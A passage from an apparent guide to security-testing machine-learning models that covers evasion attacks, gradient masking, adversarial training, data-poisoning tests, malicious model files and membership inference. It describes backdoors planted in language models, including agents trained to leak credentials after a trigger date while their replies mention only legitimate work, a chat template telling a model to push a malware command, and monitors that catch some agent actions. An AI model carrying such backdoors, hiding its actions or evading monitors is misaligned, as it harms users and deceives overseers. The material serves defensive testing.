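3. Move every input value by the step size α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or out of its valid range, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection, Π.
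5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the most successful input found on the way.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the best result overall.

In the payment example, the true label is "fraud", so the loss rises as the score falls. Four steps of size 0.05 from the original payment lower the score from 0.7 to 0.525, 0.35, 0.175 and then 0. A fifth step would exceed the limit of 0.2, so the projection would undo it. A tester who stopped after two steps would see a score of 0.35 and wrongly conclude that the payment could not be disguised within the limit.

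An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. One step is optimal for a linear model but often too crude for a neural network, because the gradient can change direction along the way.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment used two datasets of small images and cannot rule out rare inputs with much higher losses. Still, if a few restarts end with similar losses, testers will probably gain little from running more.

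### Gradients, surrogate models and queries

Computing gradients requires the model's parameters and code. The site's own testers usually have both and should normally use them, even if real attackers rarely would, because gradient attacks find weaknesses quickly. Attacking 1,000 pictures with 100 steps and five restarts takes 500,000 gradient steps, which the testers can run on their own computers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows each attack 10,000 steps or queries per picture. A query attack that used this full allowance on 1,000 pictures would send 10 million queries, which would cost €10,000 on a rented service charging a tenth of a cent per query.

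A *surrogate* is a substitute model that the testers train themselves. They run PGD on the surrogate and send only the finished inputs to the real model, hoping that both models make similar mistakes. This needs few queries, but the testers have to collect data and train a model. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) found that an attacker on tabular data doesn't need the target's architecture or training data, provided they have other data from the same distribution. The electronics shop's testers have such data in thousands of past payments, but two people with 40 stolen cards probably have none.

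Surrogates also help with models that have no gradient, such as the decision trees many companies use for fraud detection. Biggio and Roli suggest attacking a smooth substitute for such a model, but a failed attack may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy. One model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 64 percent of images correctly under surrogate and other black-box attacks, but only 46 percent when the attacker had its gradients.

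Query attacks don't need a copy. If the model returns a confidence score, the attack can make random changes one at a time and keep those that move the score in the right direction. If the model returns only a decision, the attack can start from a picture that the image site accepts and gradually make it more like the violent one, checking at each step that the site still accepts it. Two common methods, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJumpAttack, work roughly like this.

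For most teams, it makes sense to look for weaknesses with gradients first, then repeat the attack with only the access an attacker has under the threat model. For the electronics shop, the attacker has 1,000 attempts and sees no scores. Query attacks are worth running even when the testers have the parameters, because these attacks can reveal that a gradient attack is failing for technical reasons.

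### Changes that remain valid

A small change may make a database row nonsensical, whereas an altered picture is usually still a picture. In the payment example, suppose the first feature represents the country of the card's bank, which the thieves can't change. Changing the other two features within the limit of 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.3, to 0.4, and the shop still declines the payment. A tester who ignored this restriction would report a successful attack that nobody could carry out.

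Standard attack software can easily produce invalid records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran HopSkipJumpAttack on records with a category field called State. Without restrictions, the attack put numbers as high as 247,739 in that field. A version that kept the records valid took little extra time. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial fraud detection, does not count a record that breaks the rules of its domain as a realistic adversarial example.

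According to *TabularBench* (2024), tests that ignore domain constraints also overestimate robustness and lead teams to choose worse models and defences. This is surprising because an attacker with fewer restrictions should do better. A likely explanation is that an ordinary gradient attack mostly produces impossible records. If the testers then discard those records and count them as failed attacks, the model looks robust even though it was tested on few possible records. The attack therefore has to apply the constraints during its search.

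Testers can write the rules by hand, as in the shop's table of changeable fields, or extract them from data. *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules that forbid combinations of values never found in the existing records. It then runs the attack and moves each result to a nearby record that follows the rules. It fooled the model with valid records more often than earlier attacks did, and with less effort from the attacker. However, a combination can be missing from the data because nobody has tried it, such as an expensive order sent to a parcel locker at four in the morning. An attacker could still use that combination, so someone who knows the business should check the extracted rules.

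An altered record can have valid values in every field and still not represent real fraud. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts its attacks to features that a borrower could change, but acknowledges that these attacks do not fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks on applications. For example, a false income might fool the model but fail when the lender asks for a payslip. Testers should therefore send at least some altered records through the whole application process.

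Malware detectors are harder to test this way because an altered program must still work. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) distinguishes the *problem space*, which contains actual programs, from the *feature space*, which contains the numbers that a detector computes from them. PGD can easily find numbers that the detector would accept, but there may be no working program that produces them. Attacks on malware detectors therefore usually modify the program itself.

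Even then, testers have to check the result. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) points out that an altered Windows program may have a valid file format but fail to run, or may run without doing any harm. The attack fully succeeds only if the program keeps all its malicious functions. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that much earlier work on Android apps did not test this thoroughly enough. It also warns that code added to change one feature often changes others. Testers should run each altered program on an isolated machine and confirm that it still does what the original did.

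These restrictions can also help the defender. The malware paper proves that suitably designed *monotonic* models, whose score never falls as certain features increase, can resist a defined set of program changes. If adding code never lowers the score, an attacker gains nothing by padding malware with harmless material, as researchers did to fool Cylance's detector. However, the detector also cannot lower a program's score for signs that it is legitimate, so it may raise more false alarms.

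### Why the most accurate model can lose

A security evaluation curve shows how accuracy falls as ε grows. These invented results give points on the curves of two classifiers for the image site:

| Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 91% |
| 2/255 | 68% | 84% |
| 4/255 | 29% | 75% |
| 8/255 | 2% | 54% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 1% |

Model A is more accurate on unaltered pictures, but model B is already more accurate at a perturbation size of 2/255. The site's choice should depend on how many uploads are attacks and how much harm each attack does.

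The more accurate model can be easier to fool because it may rely on features that are informative but easy to change. In the shop's data, for instance, unusual browser settings might be an excellent sign of fraud until thieves learn to imitate ordinary ones. A model that relies more on the cardholder's past spending might miss a few more cases on normal days but be harder to fool. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* reports that, in tests on tabular data, the architecture with the best clean accuracy was not necessarily the most robust.

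The shape of the curve can also show where a defence stops working. Biggio and Roli tested a defence for the object-recognising robot that rejected images too unlike its training data. The defence helped against small changes but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It stopped helping against larger changes because the network could not distinguish the altered images from real members of the wrong class. A test at only one small value of ε would have missed this failure.

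### How tests make weak models look strong

Gradient attacks can fail because the model is robust or because harmful inputs exist but the gradient does not lead to them. The second case is called *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* traced it to several common design choices and found a way around each.

Some defences include an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding or image compression. An attacker can run the complete model as normal but calculate the gradient as if this operation left the image unchanged. This is called *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). It works because compression changes the image only slightly, so the approximate gradient still points in roughly the right direction.

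Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one size may be wrong for another. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws, so the attack finds a change that works for most of them.

Defences that repeatedly clean up an image before classifying it can make the gradient vanish or become enormous. An attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the cleaning process by searching only among images that the process would leave unchanged.

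With these methods, the researchers completely bypassed six of the seven defences mentioned earlier and partly bypassed the seventh, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set.

Testers can't always spot gradient masking by reading the code. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with an added image-cleaning network that had ordinary gradients throughout. The models kept 80 to 90 percent accuracy under standard PGD, but a suitable attack could break them completely.

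Tests also mislead when the attack stops too soon, as in the two-step payment example. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that combined several models. Its developers had tested it with ten steps of PGD and reported that it resisted the attack. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the test, the defence had 48 percent accuracy after ten steps and zero after 100.

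The most persistent problem is testing a defence with an attack that ignores how the defence works. By 2020, researchers knew they needed adaptive attacks, which are designed to target a specific defence, and nearly all new defences came with an attempt at one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got around all thirteen defences they examined. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original evaluations.

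Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and it may catch images altered only to fool the classifier. Adding evasion of the detector as a second goal of the attack can make the search harder. Tramèr and colleagues often did better by choosing a real image of another class and altering the original image until the network's internal representations of the two matched. The classifier then mislabels the altered image, and the detector does not flag it.

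They also warn about loss functions that do not measure whether the attack has fooled the model. If the loss is highest on an input that the model still classifies correctly, even a perfect search will fail. More computing power won't help, so the testers have to change what the attack maximises.

*The Attacker Moves Second* found that training language models against a fixed set of attacks did not protect them from adaptive ones.

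AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this could not be done. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to write attacks. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of simplified versions written as exercises. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so current agents probably do better. Asking an agent to attack a defence takes little effort, though its failure wouldn't show that the defence is sound.

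### Sanity checks, in order

Pintor and colleagues defined six measurable warning signs of the common mistakes and ordered them to avoid wasted computation. Items 1 to 6 below follow their procedure, and item 7 adds comparisons from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

1. *Is there a gradient?* Compute it for about ten inputs. If it is zero or produces an error, find the operation responsible and use BPDA, or work with the model's raw scores instead of its final probabilities.
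2. *Is the gradient stable?* Make 100 tiny random changes to each of the same inputs. If the loss changes by 10 percent or more on average, use EOT.
3. *Did the software discard a success?* Run the attack on all the test inputs. If it fooled the model at some step but returned a later input that did not, change the code to keep the best one.
4. *Had the attack finished?* If the last ten steps produced 1 percent or more of the total improvement in the loss, use more steps or another step size.
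5. *Did the attack cover the whole defence?* If an altered input fools the surrogate but not the real model, the surrogate probably lacks an important part of the defence. Include that part and repeat the attack.
6. *Does an unlimited attack succeed?* If the attack still fails, remove the limit on changes for about ten inputs. It should now always succeed, because it could turn the picture into any other picture. If it doesn't, try a different loss.
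7. *Do the results make sense together?* Several steps should work at least as well as one, and an attack with gradients at least as well as one with queries. Success should rise with ε. Trying 100,000 random changes should not fool the model on inputs where the gradient attack failed.

These corrections can greatly reduce a defence's measured accuracy. Defensive distillation, an early defence, pushed the model's outputs so close to 0 or 1 that the computer could no longer calculate useful gradients. Pintor and colleagues measured 95 percent accuracy with the original test and 1 percent when they used the raw scores. Another defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which made the loss jump erratically. Averaging the gradient and correcting two other mistakes reduced its accuracy from 67 to 9 percent. For a defence based on image compression, the original researchers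 had attacked the model without the compression and hoped the results would transfer. Including the compression reduced accuracy from 74 to 1 percent.

Pintor and colleagues chose defences that other researchers had already broken, and used 100 images for each test. Their results show that the checks can find known mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are. They also stress that a test that passes every check may still miss a stronger attack.

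Check 6 raised doubts even about respected models. When the researchers attacked six published robust classifiers without limiting the changes, some attacks failed against each one. For five of the classifiers, attacks failed on two to five of the ten images tested. These failures mean that the attacks were not working properly on some images, but they don't prove that the models are weaker than reported within the usual limits.

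Testers can also avoid relying on one weak attack by running several and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared a new attack with an older one, both strong attacks that change only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack broke 455 inputs that the older one missed, while the older one broke 263 that the new one missed. Using either attack alone would have made the models look safer than they were.

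### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each batch of examples, the software runs PGD to find the most damaging changes, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem nested in another:

minimise over w the average of [maximum over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y)]

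The nested search greatly increases the computation needed for training. With ten PGD steps, each update needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the parameters, about eleven times the usual work. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network needs much more capacity than it would for ordinary classification, which increases the computation further.

Training with an attack that takes less computation can leave a model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences that were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find harmful inputs. Fast methods that take one step per example can also collapse, leaving a model that resists the one-step attack but few others. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast method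 collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and the model reached 50.45 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The only better result in the comparison came from a method with several steps, which took several times as much computation.

Larger networks do better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a query attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. These are the most robust entries under ℓ∞ limits:

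| Test and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, but its limit on alterations is half as large, so its 62 percent is not directly comparable with the other results. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Unpublished or unlisted models may do better.

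The last column somewhat exaggerates the loss of accuracy from making models robust, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and sometimes more training data. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Those averages include older and weaker robust models.

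Raff and colleagues assumed in their break-even calculation that a robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The CIFAR-10 figures allow a more realistic version. The best robust model errs on 6.4 percent of ordinary inputs and 24.7 percent of attacks. Suppose the best ordinary model errs on 0.5 percent of ordinary inputs and on every attack. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is better only when attacks make up more than about 7 percent of inputs. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as other errors, that threshold falls to about 0.8 percent.

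All the leading entries in the table use a method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. This might interfere with gradients, so the method needs an adaptive test. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports one on a small network, where the adaptive attack did more damage than standard PGD but much of the improvement in robustness remained. That is encouraging, though the leading entries are far larger networks. RobustBench asks outside researchers for adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating a model's robustness.

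A model that resists one kind of change to its inputs often does not resist others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of adversarial training, along with lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and poor scaling to large models. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. In the worst case across attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. The image site should therefore not expect a model trained against tiny pixel changes to resist cropping, rotation or a sticker.

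Tabular models may be easier to protect. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* found that training on altered records that broke the domain's rules was enough to defend against attacks that obeyed those rules. If this holds for the shop's data, its data scientists can skip the validity step during training, although the testers still need it to measure the result.

### Choosing a tool

No single library covers all of this work. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) names three open-source collections that between them offer dozens of attacks: IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and CleverHans. The best choice depends on the model and the purpose of the test:

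- *ART* suits teams with several kinds of model, because it also handles decision trees and includes poisoning and extraction attacks.
- *Foolbox* suits quick comparisons of gradient and query attacks on neural networks.
- *CleverHans* is most useful for learning the standard attacks and reproducing older experiments.
- *AutoAttack* gives a strong first result for image classifiers with ordinary gradients and no randomness.
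- *RobustBench* lets a team download robust models and compare its own with them.
- *TabularBench* suits neural networks trained on tables whose fields must obey rules.
- *The code for Indicators of Attack Failure* checks whether a gradient attack worked properly.

Before relying on an attack library, a team should check the date of its latest release and its unresolved bugs. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks returned the last input it had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Testers can check their own version for this problem in a few minutes by recording the model's output at every step. They should also save the library's version number and settings with the results, so they can tell whether a software update might explain a later change in the success rate.

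## Testing for poisoned data and tampered model files

An evasion test needs only a finished model. A poisoning test takes longer because poisoned records have no effect until a model has trained on them. A tampered model file can do harm as soon as somebody opens it, so testers also check which files the pipeline will accept.

### Three aims of poisoning

An attacker may want to make a model worse for everyone. For example, a competitor of the image site could submit thousands of wrongly labelled pictures so that the next classifier removes ordinary photographs. The damage depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on clean text with matching models trained on partly corrupted text. They measured Δ, the relative increase in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts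 text. It roughly followed a power law, where ε is the poisoned share:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Under common smoothness assumptions, it can be proved that damage grows with the square of the share of poisoned data, so doubling the share would quadruple the damage. However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Testers should therefore try several shares instead of extrapolating from one.

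Attackers can also use poisoning to target chosen cases, as with the false reports meant to get one person's picture removed. Accuracy on everything else hardly changes, so testers have to choose the target before training and check the model's output on it afterwards.

A backdoor lets the attacker get any picture past the classifier by adding the trigger to it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the pictures in advance.

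All three can be written as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses poisoned records D_c to add to the clean data D, and training then produces the parameters w*:

maximise A(D_c, w*), where w* minimises L(D ∪ D_c, w)

An exact search would need a new training run for every candidate set of records, so testers usually try a few plausible sets.

### A controlled poisoning test

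1. *Isolate a copy of the pipeline.* Include the filters and the labelling step, and make sure that no test model can reach the live site.
2. *Define the attack.* Choose the trigger, the wrong answer, the number of records an attacker could place, and the success rate that counts as a failure of the defence.
3. *Insert marked records by the attacker's route.* Submit them through the same form or labelling service an outsider would use. Keep the list that identifies them outside the dataset, so that neither the filters nor the model can use it. Count how many reach the training set.
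4. *Train matching models.* Train several models with the poison and several without it, using the same code and settings. In the unpoisoned controls, put ordinary records in place of the poisoned ones.
5. *Compare the models.* Measure clean accuracy, then measure the attack success rate on new inputs that contain the trigger. Give the controls the same inputs.
6. *Repeat with other numbers of records*, then delete the poisoned models.

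If the filters stop every poisoned record, the testers should also insert some directly after the filters to find out how much the site depends on filtering.

Suppose the image site retrains on 200,000 pictures, including some that users have successfully defended against removal. The testers upload violent pictures with a small yellow square in one corner, and other test accounts vote to mark them "acceptable". The testers train four models for each number of records. All the figures in this table are invented:

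| Marked pictures submitted | Reached the training set | Clean accuracy | New violent pictures with the square that the model accepts (range over four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 | 95.1% | 7% (6–8%) |
| 125 | 80 | 95.2% | 8% (6–11%) |
| 250 | 160 | 95.0% | 41% (12–79%) |
| 500 | 320 | 95.0% | 84% (80–88%) |

Accuracy on clean data does not reveal the attack, even when it works 84 percent of the time. The control shows that the classifier would have accepted 7 percent of these pictures anyway, so the poison accounts for the other 77 percentage points. The testers should also try a blue square. If that works too, the model has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, and ordinary users may trigger it by accident.

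The row for 250 submissions shows why one training run is not enough. The success of real backdoors can vary as much between runs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. In one set of four runs that differed only in random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so the loss did not reveal this variation.

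The team now has to work out whether an outsider could submit 250 pictures. If each account can defend five pictures a month, an attacker needs 50 accounts to defend them all in one month, plus others to vote. The team could limit how many pictures from new accounts enter training, then repeat the test to see whether the limit works.

Most teams cannot afford to train a large language model several times for a test. They can instead test the fine-tuning stage, which uses less data, or continue training from a saved intermediate version of the model.

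### Why a fixed number of documents changes the risk

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

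At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

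The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

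Even so, if 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a team should not lower its estimate of the risk because its dataset is large. If an attacker instead needed 0.1 percent of the text, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. That number would grow with the dataset, so a team might reasonably consider a very large one safe. When the number needed is fixed, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

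Checking a random sample can also miss poisoned data. As in the earlier check for attacks, if a sample of 1,000 is clean, up to about 0.3 percent of the data could still be poisoned. For the image site's 200,000 pictures, that is 600 poisoned pictures, nearly twice as many as the most successful attack used in the invented test. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, staff would have to read about 1.2 million to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

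The attacker still has to get the documents into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of simulated comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

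That number includes the pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 successful posts, which automated software could easily make. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate does not account for spam filters and moderators. They also found that text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data, so testers should measure a route before they assume it works.

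Studies of more harmful behaviour suggest that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 percent of the time. None was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the installed backdoors also acted without the trigger, which makes them easier to discover.

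Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, and the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the text, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. A rare string used as the trigger instead, planted in other text, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4 percent.

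The attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents to be reliable. But all the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text. The effect in much larger models is also unclear. This backdoor grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. A team should therefore test the behaviour it fears most instead of adopting a threshold from a paper.

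### How opening a model file can run code

A pickle file stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it in memory. Some instructions name a function for Python to call and the values to pass to it. This is useful when a model contains unusual parts that only its own library can rebuild. But an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the file. The attacker's code then has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

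*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In March 2025, about 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle models. Many of these repositories also offered a safer format, so the danger depends on which file the user's software loads.

PyTorch has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, 15.4 percent had a model this loader could not open. Some libraries turn off the restriction to keep such models working, so testers should check the setting in the running system as well as in the team's own code.

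Code can also come from elsewhere in a repository. A settings file may make the loading software run Python files supplied with the model before it reads any parameters. Users normally have to permit this, but *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a popular image-generation library that let a malicious repository run code without permission.

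### Testing the pipeline with a harmless marker

To find out whether the pipeline would run an attacker's code, testers can build a file that does something harmless when it loads. For example, it could write the time, the machine's name and the account's name to a test log. If that entry appears, the file ran code, and the account name shows what permissions an attacker would have had. The testers then offer the pipeline a set of files:

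| Test file | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with a valid signature | Accept it |
| The same model without a signature | Refuse it before loading |
| The signed model with one parameter changed | Refuse it before loading |
| An old signed model that the team has retired | Refuse it |
| Pickle file that contains the marker, signed with a test key that the pipeline accepts | Refuse it, with no entry in the log |
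| Model whose settings point to code that contains the marker, signed with the same key | Refuse it, with no entry in the log |
| Approved model whose publisher has since changed the file | Keep using the approved version |

The ordinary model is the control. If the pipeline rejects it too, the other rejections may only mean the service is broken. The marker files need a valid signature because otherwise the signature check would stop them, and the testers would learn nothing about the loader.

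The pipeline should also check a file's signature before loading it. If it refuses an unsigned file but the marker still appears in the log, the software must have loaded the file first, and an attacker's code would already have run. Testers should try every place where the team opens models, including notebooks, evaluation jobs and format converters, because strict checks on a production server do not protect a data scientist's laptop.

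### What scanners miss in public repositories

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but most pickle scanners only check the function names in a file against a list of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues made two files that got past two scanners. One used functions that were missing from the lists, and the other reached a listed function indirectly.

Scanners also raise many false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) states that about 98 percent of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face were false alarms. At that rate, a user who investigates 50 warnings can expect to find one real threat, and many users will stop investigating.

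The same researchers labelled 727 files, 79 of them malicious, and tested four existing scanners, which had F1 scores between 7 and 63 percent. An F1 score reaches 100 percent only if a scanner finds every malicious file and raises no false alarms. The researchers' own machine learning scanner scored 90 percent, and 81 percent on another team's dataset. It also detected all nine files that others had designed to evade scanners, but this was not an adaptive test because the files were not designed to evade this particular scanner.

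In March 2026, someone uploaded to Hugging Face a fake copy of the Qwen2 language model that gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, every scanner on the site missed the malicious code because it was inside a type of archive they could not read. The person who found it reported it three days after the upload.

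In November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that stole passwords. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of these models contained no parameters and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Model files can be malicious even in formats that do not run code on loading. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Two had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the model's parameters, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. One copy was compressed so that antivirus software would not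 recognise it.

The attacker later changed the *chat template*, the part of the file that formats a conversation as text for the model. The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program. A team that had approved the original file and then downloaded the update without checking it would have received the new template.

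Five models in 3.27 million repositories is very few, but the scan looked for particular tricks in one format, so the true number of malicious models is probably higher. The "2400+ victims" in the title are downloads, and one person may download a file several times. Nobody knows how many users ran the command.

### What a failed attack proves

If a poisoning test does not produce a backdoor, it shows only that a certain number of records, with one trigger and one route, did not work in those training runs. Another trigger or a few hundred more records might succeed. The test also provides no evidence about backdoors already in a downloaded model.

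Finding an existing backdoor is much harder because the testers don't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

Ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal poisoning. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, against 58.3 percent for the clean model. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained leaked credentials only when the system date was in 2026, so tests with 2025 dates would have missed the leak. Asking the agents what they had done would not have revealed it either, because their replies mentioned only the legitimate work.

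Some methods look for signs that don't depend on the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues raised a model's *temperature*, which makes its choice of words more random. One of their smaller models then generated attempts to leak credentials on 1.28 percent of ordinary requests. A tester who sent 1,000 requests could expect about 13 attempts, but would need to recognise them as malicious. Further training by the attacker may have reduced the rate to 0.66 percent, although the margins of error overlap.

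They also built a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens. It caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. All the malicious actions were the same upload command, so it is unclear how well the monitor would detect others. It also stops only harmful actions, so it would not detect an image classifier that accepts pictures with a yellow square.

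Since a backdoor with an unknown trigger could survive all these tests, the team also needs to know where its data and models came from. Even a well-known source can be compromised. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems that July. A team should therefore check a download against the publisher's signature as well as the information on the download site. If a source turns out to be poisoned, provenance records let the team withdraw and retrain the affected models without finding the trigger.

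## Testing for leaked training data and copied models

Some attackers try to recover the records a model was trained on or copy the model itself. They often need only ordinary queries, but a tester usually has to train extra models to measure the risk reliably.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model is usually more confident about a record it has trained on. The simplest membership inference attack labels every record whose loss is below a threshold as a member of the training set. But some records are easier than others. The image site's model may have a low loss on a sharp photograph of a street fight that it never trained on, and a high loss on a blurred one that was in its training set.

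Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, avoid this problem by working out what to expect for each record separately. To find out whether the site trained on a particular picture, a tester would:

1. Collect similar pictures and draw many random training sets from them.
2. Train a *shadow model*, an imitation of the target, on each set, adding the picture in question to half of them.
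3. Note the confidence p that each shadow model gives the picture's true class, and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the picture and another to those that did not.
5. Query the target model and convert its confidence in the same way.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

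The result is the likelihood ratio, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each curve:

Λ = p(observed | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(observed | μ_out, σ²_out)

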